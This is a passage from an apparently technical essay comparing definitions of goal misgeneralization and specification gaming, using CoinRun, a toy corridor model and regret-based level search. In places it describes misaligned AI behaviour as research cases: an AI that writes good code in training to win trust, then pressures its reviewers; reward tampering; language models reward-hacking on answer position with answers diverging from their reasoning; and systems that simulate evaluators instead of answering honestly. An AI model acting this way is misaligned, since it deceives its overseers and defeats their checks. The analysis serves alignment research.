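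The repair argument gives the direction of the change but not the amount of new data the designers will need. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region of the maze's upper right corner, and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the corridor, an agent that has trained longer is also harder to correct. With weights of (2, 4), it goes left towards the coin only about once in 400 attempts, so under reward A it would need about 400 of the new corridors, on average, to earn its first reward there. The designers would probably do better to retrain from scratch on a mix of both kinds of corridor.

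Retraining tests also have to keep the old situations in training. After the single rewarded move to the left under reward A, the agent's chance of finding a coin on the right falls from 0.95 to 0.58. One more rewarded move to the right raises it to 0.92 and leaves the chance of finding a coin on the left at 0.78.

Even when the reward is right, designers may find it simpler to switch to another acceptable objective than to find training situations that teach the original one, as the commenter who gave the red-door example concedes.

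The values a reward assigns outside the training states also determine whether the score will reveal the failure. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed systems for goal misgeneralization. If each CoinRun team monitors its agent only by its own reward, the team with the coin reward will see the score fall when the coin moves, but the careless team will see no drop because its agent still collects 10 points for reaching the end.

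All of these uses concern what the designers do next with a reward function, so the old rule's values outside the training states matter only if someone keeps using it to train or score agents. If the careless team notices its mistake and switches to the coin reward before adding levels, it doesn't matter what the old rule would have given on those levels.

For the same reason, designers who rely on human feedback don't have to guess, before retraining, what people would have rewarded. In the pull-request example, they could add training tasks in which the AI can pressure its reviewers, and see how the reviewers respond. If the reviewers still reject bad code, their feedback will discourage the AI from pressuring them. If some give in and training counts their clicks as reward, the next model will learn that pressure works.

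## How can goal misgeneralization be defined if retraining cannot decide?

One could use the retraining test to define goal misgeneralization, so that a competent failure in deployment counts if it remains after the designers retrain the system from the same seed under the intended reward. When the original and intended rewards agree on every visited transition, the failure always remains, so the definition counts every competent failure in deployment as goal misgeneralization, whatever reward the designers wrote. Both failures would count in CoinRun, the one from the team with the coin reward and the one from the team with the careless reward. The teams could have reached the same conclusion without a second run by checking whether the rewards the agent received in training were correct.

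The retraining criterion and the question about training rewards can give different answers once some of those rewards are wrong. To compare the definitions in the literature, suppose that four CoinRun training runs each produce an agent that runs past a displaced coin in the test levels:

- Coin reward: the published set-up, with the coin at the right-hand end of every training level.
- End reward: the same levels with the careless rule, which pays for reaching the right-hand end.
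- Misplaced coins: in 2 per cent of the training levels the coin lies somewhere along the way, and by mistake the program pays for reaching the end of those levels and gives nothing for the coin.
- Missed payments: the coin is at the end of every training level, but in a random 2 per cent of levels the program fails to pay.

The last two runs have wrong rewards in the same share of levels, but correcting them has very different effects. With misplaced coins, the corrected run matches the experiment in which Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels, where their agents missed it much less often than in their original experiment. With missing rewards, the corrected run is that original experiment, in which the agent ignored the coin. Under the retraining criterion, the failure after misplaced coins is therefore due to the reward, while the failure after missing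 rewards is due to the learned goal.

### Goal-directed behaviour with a low score

The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues, as described earlier, requires low test reward and behaviour that looks more like a goal-directed agent's than an undirected device's. To check the behaviour, they calculate the probability of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, in two ways:

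p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over devices d

The first line averages over agents that each pursue some reward function R. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight that R gets before anyone has watched the policy, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R produces trajectory τ. A device d has no goal and chooses actions by applying a fixed rule to what it observes. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories.

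Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities in a maze on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible agent heads for one particular cell, with some random moves. The devices detect only the type of cell directly ahead, so they predict purposeful routes badly. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean the description fits better.

| Behaviour in the maze | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
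|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the policy that goes to the old place, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means that its route is about 8 million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, if the logarithms are natural. The formula correctly classifies the wanderer as not an agent. It gives the same value, 0.9999, to the policy that misgeneralizes and the one that always finds the goal, so only the test reward distinguishes them.

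The check shows that the formula can distinguish purposeful routes from aimless ones in a small maze, but the trajectories came from simple rules, not trained agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they skipped the calculation and relied on finding a plausible goal that fitted the agent's behaviour.

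The prior matters because every policy is optimal for some reward function, as a comment under Ngo's post points out. Even the wanderer's path is optimal under a reward function that rewards exactly those steps. The definition can exclude aimless behaviour only if the prior gives such contrived reward functions little weight.

### How low is low?

The definition does not specify how low the test reward has to be. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, because the coin often lay on its path. That score looks low only when compared with the 55.50 per cent achieved by a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they saw the agent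 continue to the right past coins.

A different standard comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They want to separate catastrophic results from results that are merely worse than the best possible, and they begin with a baseline value: the expected total reward if nobody deploys an agent at all. Anything below it is harmful. (To measure how harmful, they use a second reference value, which is the expected reward of a sequence of states unrelated to human preferences.)

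If "low" meant below the baseline value, the definition would cover harmful failures but exclude CoinRun, the field's standard example of goal misgeneralization. The baseline in CoinRun is 0, because nobody collects the coin when there is no agent in the level, and an agent that stumbles on the coin in more than half the levels does better. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues would still qualify, because it followed its misleading partner into large negative rewards, whereas doing nothing would usually have earned it 0 or 1.

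The definition also leaves open which reward should be used to score the agent at test time. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", which assumes that the designers specified what they wanted. This assumption holds for the coin-reward run but not for the end-reward run. If the training reward is used for scoring, as it is elsewhere in their paper, the end-reward agent's behavior counts as specification gaming.

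Even the training reward can give two scores for the same behaviour if an agent tampers with the mechanism that delivers its reward. Ngo notes that such an agent might receive high reward for behaviour that an untampered copy of the reward function would score very low. He puts these cases in a separate category, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

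### Capable of the intended goal, consistent with another

Shah and colleagues use a definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. The tuning might consist of a better prompt or a little extra training. They call the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting:

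1. the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal;
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

None of this requires the model to represent a goal internally.

One of their examples involves no reward function. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When given 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. The user replied that it was 6, and Gopher correctly answered 8. So the model could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. A retraining test has no reward function to replace here, because the examples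 in the prompt serve as the training.

The definition by Langosco and colleagues doesn't include the first condition. A CoinRun agent might head purposefully for the end of the level and be unable to learn to turn back for a coin behind it. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization if the agent's score is low, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

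Their idea of capability depends heavily on the tuning method, though, and they describe it as provisional. The corridor agent with weights (2, 4) needs about 400 attempts by trial and error to earn its first reward for a coin on the left. An untrained agent goes left half the time and needs about two. By that comparison, the trained agent isn't capable of reaching a coin on the left, although walking left is no harder than walking right. The designers could instead demonstrate the correct move and have the agent adjust its weights, at the same learning rate, to make that move more likely. The first demonstration would bring its weights to about (3.00, 2.01) and the second to (3.73, 0.54). It would then go left with probability 0.93, so the same agent would fail the capability condition if tuned by trial and error and pass it if tuned with demonstrations.

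Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler check. On levels where the intended goal and the substitute goal call for different behaviour, they score each trained policy once with the true reward for reaching the cheese and once with a reward for the substitute, such as reaching the corner. They never train on the substitute reward. The results for the substitute reward mirrored those for the true one, which suggests that policies that missed the cheese had kept enough skill to pursue the other goal. The two scores directly show the second and third of Shah and colleagues' conditions. They give only indirect evidence for the first, since a policy that can reach the corner might not be able to find the cheese.

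Armstrong and colleagues offer a more compact definition. Let R be the true reward and R′ some other reward, and let π^R and π^R′ be policies that maximize them. A policy π misgeneralizes if there is an R′ such that:

π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R in the training environments

π ≈ π^R′, but π is unlike π^R, in the test environments

Taken literally, these conditions do not depend on which reward the designers used. They cover both the end-reward agent and the coin-reward agent, because the two agents behave identically and the true reward is the same. The definition therefore includes any case of specification gaming in which a bad reward produced good behaviour in training and purposeful bad behaviour later.

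### Good feedback in training

Shah and colleagues also distinguish the two failures by the feedback in training. A failure is specification gaming if the feedback on the actual training data was incorrect. It is goal misgeneralization if that feedback was correct but underspecified, meaning that several goals fit it equally well, and the system generalized badly.

Defining goal misgeneralization by whether the training feedback was correct avoids having to decide what the reward would have been in situations that never arose in training. It also helps designers choose a fix. They can correct the feedback if it was bad, and if it was good, they can add more varied training data or change how the system generalizes. Under this definition, the coin-reward run and the end-reward run are both goal misgeneralization, because every reward given in training was correct.

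It is hard to decide what counts as good feedback. In the long version of the pull-request story, the AI writes useful code during training only to win the programmers' trust. If feedback is good when it rewards good work and does not reward bad work, the programmers' feedback was good and the later disaster is goal misgeneralization. A stricter standard would require feedback to reward good work only when the system did it for acceptable reasons. By that standard, the programmers gave bad feedback every time they approved a useful change written to deceive them, and the disaster is specification gaming. To apply the stricter standard, the designers would need to know why the AI wrote the code, which they cannot tell from its output.

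A smaller gap is that a training log records only how people rated what the system did, while judging the feedback process may also require knowing how good the feedback would have been on other actions the system could have taken in the same situation. Suppose programmers would have marked the system down if it had left out a requested feature to avoid creating a security hole. One might then call their feedback process bad even though every rating in the log is correct.

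The definition also needs a rule for cases where only some of the feedback is wrong. In the run with missed rewards, 98 per cent of the levels gave the correct reward. If a single error makes the feedback bad, nearly every system trained with human ratings had bad feedback, and goal misgeneralization would almost never occur in practice. If the definition allows some errors, someone has to choose a limit. A limit on the number of errors would treat misplaced coins and missed rewards alike, even though correcting the rewards would repair only one of the two agents.

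### The main cause of the failure

Ngo's proposal, described earlier, avoids a fixed limit by measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. Techniques that trace a model's outputs to particular training examples might help with this. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the inductive biases were so strong that almost no change to the rewards would have prevented it.

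In the misplaced-coins run, correcting the reward in the 2,000 levels (2 per cent of 100,000) would probably remove much of the failure, so under Ngo's proposal the failure comes from the training rewards. In the missed-payments run, correcting the reward in the same number of levels leaves the coin at the right-hand end of every level, and the agent would presumably still run past a coin placed elsewhere. The coin-reward and end-reward runs have no incorrect rewards to correct, so neither failure comes from the training rewards.

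These conclusions match the retraining criterion's in all four cases. The two approaches can differ because retraining corrects every wrong reward at once, while Ngo asks how many corrections it takes to remove the failure. The designers could find out by retraining with 500 of the 2,000 levels corrected, then with 1,000 and 1,500, and seeing when the failure disappears. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of a system's rewards were wrong and that the failure disappeared only after the designers had corrected nearly all of them. Under the retraining criterion, the reward would clearly be at fault. Ngo's measure would give a less clear answer, because the inductive biases had kept producing the failure despite many corrections.

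Ngo calls the distinction rough, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does. In CoinRun, the training levels also contributed to the failure. More varied levels would have prevented it without any change to the rewards or the learning algorithm, so it is somewhat arbitrary to name the inductive bias as the main cause. The classification of a failure can also change as training methods improve. If designers learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour, they will be able to penalize more than they can today, and failures that now count as goal misgeneralization will count as mistakes in the reward. Ngo regards this as an advantage, because a mistake in the reward is easier to see and fix.

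### Training that cannot tell two goals apart

The most recent formal treatment of goal misgeneralization is *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which defines the term and proves that some kinds of training always risk it. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't check.

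They describe training by a utility function U, which plays the part of the reward, and a set of distributions, each of which is one way that the circumstances of the environment can vary. A system is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it follows a policy that is optimal for U on every one of them. Two more definitions concern a second utility function, Ũ:

- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, on every training distribution, they have exactly the same set of optimal policies.
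- Ũ diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U compared with the best possible policy.

Under this definition, a system misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable for a utility function U in training, but on new distributions it is robustly capable for some other utility function and scores very badly on U.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a training procedure that might return any system that is robustly capable in training. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the procedure may return a system that misgeneralizes. The proof uses a system that follows an optimal policy for Ũ everywhere. On the training distributions, U and Ũ have the same optimal policies, so the system is also optimal for U there and the procedure might return it. On the distribution where the two functions diverge, the system performs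 very badly according to U.

Ambiguity compares only the best policies, so it is a weaker requirement than agreement on every visited transition. Lemma 1 therefore covers pairs of rewards that the induction proof does not. But it shows only that a misgeneralizing agent is a possible result of retraining, whereas the induction proof shows that retraining from the same seed must return the same agent.

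Friedl and colleagues say that a procedure "may" return a system if, for all the developers know, it could do so. "May" therefore refers to a gap in the developers' knowledge and not to a probability. In the corridor, training is ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, but an agent that starts with zero weights learns to go to the coin when the constant feature is ½. Developers who had worked this out would know that their procedure favours the intended goal, so the lemma would not apply to them. Nobody understands the inductive biases of large networks well enough to make such a calculation.

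### An evaluator who never errs in training

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to systems that answer questions. In one example, an AI labels code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels. If the engineer is right about all the code in training, the AI might learn to say whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer will think. Both policies get perfect scores in training. After training, they differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

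Their Theorem 5.2 generalizes the example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some on a distribution outside it. Then any training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may return one that simulates the evaluator instead of one that is honest.

Whether the simulator counts as goal misgeneralization depends on which function is taken as U, as in the end-reward run. Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparison with the training objective, which in this theorem is the evaluator's best guess. A system that simulates the evaluator maximizes that objective everywhere, including on the code that the engineer gets wrong, so by this definition it has not misgeneralized. Their proof instead takes U to be a function that rewards true answers and Ũ to be the evaluator's judgement, which is possible because training does not distinguish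 between them. Under either choice, the theorem correctly identifies a system that training might produce.

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. If training includes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. This theorem (5.1) holds for almost all environments in which the system makes one decision that affects nothing except its own score. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, this bad result is possible but not certain. If the mistakes are noise that the system can't predict, it may still have reason to be honest.

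These theorems are about answering questions, so they don't cover CoinRun, but the distinction fits the two runs with wrong rewards. Misplaced coins are learnable, because the agent can see when the coin is not at the end, and the program always rewards reaching the end in those levels. An agent that maximizes its training reward has to run past the coin. Missing rewards are noise, because nothing on the screen shows which levels will withhold the reward. Reaching the coin is therefore worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 points on average instead of 10, and the best policy in the training levels is unchanged.

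### The verdicts compared

In this table, "misgeneralization" means goal misgeneralization, and "gaming" means that the definition puts the failure down to the reward.

| Definition | Coin reward | End reward | Misplaced coins | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure remains after retraining | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization | Gaming | Misgeneralization |
| Langosco and colleagues | Misgeneralization | Gaming | Depends on the test reward | Misgeneralization |
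| Shah and colleagues | Misgeneralization | Gaming | Depends on the test reward | Misgeneralization |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization |
| Good feedback in training, no errors allowed | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization | Gaming | Gaming |
| Main cause (Ngo) | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization | Gaming | Misgeneralization |
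| Friedl and colleagues | Misgeneralization | Gaming | Depends on the test reward | Misgeneralization |

Some of these entries depend on further assumptions. The verdicts of misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition hold only if the designers can quickly tune the agent to fetch displaced coins. Under Armstrong and colleagues' definition, the agent with misplaced coins counts as misgeneralizing only if "≈" allows different behaviour in 2 per cent of the training levels. Friedl and colleagues' definition requires policies to be optimal in training, and real CoinRun agents are only close to optimal.

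All seven definitions classify the coin-reward run the same way, which helps explain why CoinRun became the standard example and why it can't show which definition is best. They classify the end-reward run differently, although its agent is identical to the coin-reward agent. The three definitions that classify the end-reward run as gaming all compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its training reward.

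With misplaced coins, applying those three definitions requires knowing whether the mistake was in the reward code or only in the training levels, and the training log does not record this. If the mistake is in the reward code, the same code will reward the agent for running past coins in the test, so its score will be high and the failure counts as gaming. If the mistake was confined to the training levels, for instance because someone entered the wrong rewards by hand, the correct coin reward applies in the test, so the score is low and the same agent has misgeneralized.

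The definitions differ in how much information they require about situations outside training. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires the reward's values in the test levels, a standard for a low score and a prior over goals. Shah and colleagues' definition requires knowing which behaviour the scoring function favours in the test and how quickly the model would learn that behaviour there. Friedl and colleagues' definition requires the gap in utility between the agent's policy and the best possible policy on the new distributions. Armstrong and colleagues' definition requires knowing how an agent that maximized the true reward would behave in the test, but not the reward that the designers wrote.

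The retraining criterion, Ngo's proposal and the definition by training feedback use no reward values from outside training, but someone must still judge that the deployed behaviour is bad, since otherwise there is no failure to classify. Making that judgement is usually easier than writing a full reward function. The CoinRun designers have to know that they don't want the agent to run past the coin, but not how many points it should lose for doing so. Ngo's proposal and the retraining criterion also depend on how a differently trained agent would behave in deployment. The designers can find this out only by training such an agent, unless the rewards in the log were all correct.

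## Which experiments can tell the candidate rewards apart?

An experiment can separate two candidate rewards only if it includes a distinguishing state, one where the rewards give different values. For the coin reward and the careless reward, any level with the coin away from the right-hand end provides one. The designers can run both reward functions on such a level, which shows how the written rules differ and needs no agent. They can put a trained agent in it to see what the agent has learned to pursue. Or they can add it to training, where the difference can affect what the agent learns.

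Shah and colleagues give an example small enough to design such a test by hand. A program learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. It scores each flight with three weights, for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. In the training examples, she chooses a non-stop night flight over several one-stop flights, some cheaper and some in the daytime. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain these choices equally well, although they imply that she likes expensive night flights.

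More examples of the same kind might never expose the mistake, but a choice between two non-stop flights would. Suppose a daytime flight costs 4 units and a night flight costs 8. Alice's true weights score them −4 and −11, so she prefers the daytime flight. The mistaken weights score them 4 and 10, which favors the night flight. Including this one choice in the training examples would have ruled out the mistaken weights.

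### Testing a finished agent

Langosco and colleagues tested an agent in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. This test can tell a reward for yellow things from a reward for lines, because the two differed there for the first time. The agent usually preferred the gem. The researchers placed both objects at random across 102 trials, so a habit of going to one part of the maze can't explain the preference.

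Letting the CoinRun agent pass through a wall distinguished two descriptions of its goal, "move right" and "move to the wall". Ordinary levels can't distinguish them, because an agent that reaches a solid wall can't go any further right. The result is evidence against "move to the wall", but it doesn't prove that "move right" fully describes the goal, because the test can't rule out other goals that would produce the same behavior.

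When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, their agent still collected some coins from the middle of levels, which might have meant that it was partly seeking coins. To check, they made the coin invisible and tested the agent again. Its average reward hardly changed, so it had probably been hitting those coins by accident on its way to the end.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran object-choice tests on a much larger scale. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. With only that object in the maze, rewards for red things, for crosses and for red crosses all give the same values. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for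 each pair.

The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs. The training reward did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two objects.

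Shape usually influenced behaviour more than colour did in these tests, the reverse of the yellow gem result. The two experiments used different objects and mazes, and very different amounts of training (3 million steps per stage against 200 million). Designers therefore can't assume that agents in general prefer one kind of feature, and have to test their own agent.

Most of the 108 agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they often still valued features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could change the final preferences considerably. So the retraining test requires a new agent trained from scratch. If the designers instead continue training the failed agent under the corrected reward, the failure may remain because of what the agent learned earlier.

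All of these tests tell us something about the learned goal, but they can't identify which reward the designers wrote. This is because the two CoinRun teams' agents are identical and would make the same choices in any test that doesn't show them their reward.

### Adding distinguishing states to training

Training on states where the two rewards differ can change the learned goal, and sometimes very few such states are enough. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels made the failure much rarer. In that experiment, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents separately so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and those agents then found coins throughout the level.

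The maze experiment with the growing cheese region was less encouraging. The agents kept using location as a guide even when the cheese was no longer reliably in the exact corner, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

Monster Gridworld, where longer training episodes fixed the failure, shows most clearly that visiting states where the rewards differ may not be enough. Each episode starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid. The agents trained on 25-step episodes ate some apples and received points for them, but they never received a point for picking up a shield, so a reward for shields would have disagreed with the real one many times in training. Shah and colleagues point out that training did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. But monsters were nearly always present, so an agent that overvalued shields still did well,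 and training did little to correct it.

The failure was also partial. In the 200-step tests, the agents' behaviour fell between collecting shields only when monsters were present and always preferring shields to apples. For each training length, the researchers trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the figures over the remaining eight.

Each of these experiments kept the reward function the same and changed the training situations. Adding levels shows whether a given reward teaches the intended goal in a wider range of situations, while the retraining test shows whether the original reward caused the failure in the original training. If designers correct the reward and add levels at the same time, and the failure disappears, they can't tell which change was responsible. To find out, they need to train under both rewards on the new levels and compare the results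 with training on the old ones.

A language model can learn an answer's position, as the CoinRun agent learned the coin's. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. On these questions, a reward for correct answers and a reward for choosing A agree. The trained models pursued the position, and the options they selected diverged from their written reasoning. Questions with the correct answer elsewhere separate the two rewards. Further training of the same models on an unbiased set reversed the preference for the position, though unevenly. This shows that the habit can be undone, but not what the models would have learned from the unbiased questions alone.

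### The corridor with some coins on the left

The corridor agent lets us follow the effect of new training situations step by step. In the original version, the coin was always on the right, so reward A (reach the coin) and reward B (reach the right-hand end) produced the same weights. Now suppose the coin is on the left in 10 per cent of training episodes.

The features are (1, 2) with the coin on the right and (−1, 2) with the coin on the left. Both weights start at zero, so the agent goes each way half the time. A rewarded move to the right adds half of the feature values to the weights, and a rewarded move to the left subtracts half of them. Since half of all moves earn the reward, the average first update is a quarter of:

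- Reward A: 0.9 × (1, 2) + 0.1 × (1, −2) = (1, 1.6)
- Reward B: 0.9 × (1, 2) + 0.1 × (−1, 2) = (0.8, 2)

With matched seeds, the two training runs now diverge in the first episode that has the coin on the left, because exactly one of the two reward functions rewards the agent whichever way it goes. The chance of at least one such episode among the first 22 is about 90 per cent.

Yet agent A first learns to favor going right, even when the coin is on the left. After the average first update its weights are (0.25, 0.4), so with the coin on the left its preference for going right is −0.25 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.55, and it goes right with probability 0.63. Agent B does so with probability 0.69. Going right still earns the reward in nine tenths of the episodes, and the constant feature gets most of the credit because it is larger.

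What corrects agent A is its own success in the common episodes. Let p be its probability of going right with the coin on the right, and q the same probability with the coin on the left. The average update changes its preference for going right when the coin is on the left by

2.7 × p(1 − p) − 0.5 × q(1 − q)

The first term comes from episodes with the coin on the right. As the agent masters them, p approaches 1 and this term shrinks. The agent still makes many mistakes with the coin on the left, so the second term stays large and eventually exceeds the first.

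If agent A makes the average update every time, q climbs to about 0.82 over the first 11 updates, then falls and drops below one half after 42 updates. After 100 updates, the agent fetches a coin on the left about nine times in ten. Under reward B, both terms push to the right, so q only rises. The table gives the probability that the agent goes to a coin on the left after 100 average updates.

| | Coin always on the right in training | Coin on the left in 10 per cent of training episodes |
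|---|---|---|
| Reward A: reach the coin | About 2 per cent | About 91 per cent |
| Reward B: reach the right-hand end | About 2 per cent | About 1 per cent |

Only the right-hand column separates the rewards, and only if training lasts long enough. If the designers had stopped after 11 updates, both agents would have headed away from the coin more than four times in five, and the designers would have concluded that correcting the reward made little difference. The correction takes longer to begin when left-hand coins are rarer. If the coin is on the left 10 per cent of the time, the correction begins when q(1 − q) is 5.4 times as large as p(1 − p). At 1 per cent, it has to be about 59 times as large.

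### Searching for levels with high regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, designers can try to train on them more often without knowing in advance which ones they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that runs to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese has low regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that picks high-regret levels therefore tends to pick the ones that expose the wrong goal.

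Their first theorem explains why ordinary training can fail. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of training levels is distinguishing, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training might find a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere. This policy does as well as possible on the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, and therefore at most ε.

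The same policy can do badly in deployment. If a share β of deployment levels is distinguishing, and the policy loses more than C on each of them, its average loss in deployment exceeds βC. For example, if α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, its loss is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could return such a policy. It doesn't account for the inductive biases that affect whether training will.

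The second theorem concerns minimax-regret training, which minimizes a policy's regret on the worst mix of levels for that policy. A policy that is optimal in every level has no regret on any mix, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the policy's regret is at most ε on every mix, including the one in deployment. In the example, it would lose at most 0.01. This holds if the policy can observe the whole level and the search can choose every level that deployment might contain.

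To test this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves around a grid. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another, it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the rewards from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also ran the games with shares of zero and 100 per cent.

One study compared ordinary random sampling of levels with two search methods. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a level that distinguishes the rewards, but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

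With random sampling, agents needed about 10 per cent distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough, so a percentage that works in one game may not work in another. All the search methods succeeded in the corner game with 1 per cent distinguishing levels. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. It then largely avoided the failure in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

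Training longer with random sampling was a poor substitute for the search methods. When 0.1 per cent of the levels in the dish game distinguished the two rewards, random sampling gradually began to work after 200 million steps. With fewer such levels, random sampling did not achieve even in 1.5 billion steps what most of the search methods achieved in 200 million.

In the dish game, the dish's extra input channels are the counterpart to the corridor's constant feature. The researchers encoded the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they gave the dish only one channel, all the methods avoided the failure fairly well, even when few levels distinguished the two rewards. Adding channels made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the search methods.

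The search for levels that distinguish the rewards can fail when it relies on a poor estimate of the best possible return. Outside small games, nobody can compute that return exactly, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom earn a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate understated how useful the distinguishing levels were. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling.

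Searching for levels with low scores instead of high regret fails more badly, because it collects levels that no agent could solve. In the corner game, mazes with unreachable cheese, from which the agents learned almost nothing, made up about 80 per cent of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent of the generator's ordinary levels.

A search can find only the distinguishing levels that it can generate. When the training mix contained no such levels, the main version of ACCEL could not add any, and the agent learned the wrong goal. A version whose edits moved the cheese to a random place, or swapped the numbers of keys and chests, succeeded with the same training mix.

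Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. The assumption fails for the careless CoinRun team. Under its rule, an agent that takes the quickest route to the right-hand end has no regret in any level, wherever the coin is. Regret would not lead the search to show it more levels with misplaced coins, and the second theorem would guarantee that the agent keeps earning the careless reward. A search that uses the coin reward would find high regret in the same levels.

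The choice of regret estimate also affects whether the induction proof still applies. The estimate from past returns uses only rewards the agent has received. If two reward functions agree on all of those, including the ones from levels tried out for the store, the search picks the same levels under both. The exact calculation finds the best route under the reward function, even if the agent has never taken it. If the agent wanders without reaching the cheese or the corner, it receives nothing under either reward function, but the exact regret can still differ between the two. The search may then choose different levels, and the two training runs can diverge before the agent has received different rewards.

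### When no distinguishing state is available

Sometimes designers can't produce a distinguishing state before deployment and can only observe the agent's behaviour in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much that behaviour reveals. They assume that the agent correctly believes what its decisions lead to in the training environment, that it chooses what it expects to be best, and that observers can see the utility it is maximizing. Under these assumptions, observers can be sure that the agent won't make a decision that would be a mistake under every set of beliefs that fits the observations.

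One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 of every 100 patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 would succeed for all 40 of them and treatment 0 for 20. The designers want to deploy the AI on patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to this level. The AI has no evidence about how the other 60 patients would respond at that level, so it might expect treatment 1 to succeed for anywhere from 40 to 100 of every 100 patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20 to 80.

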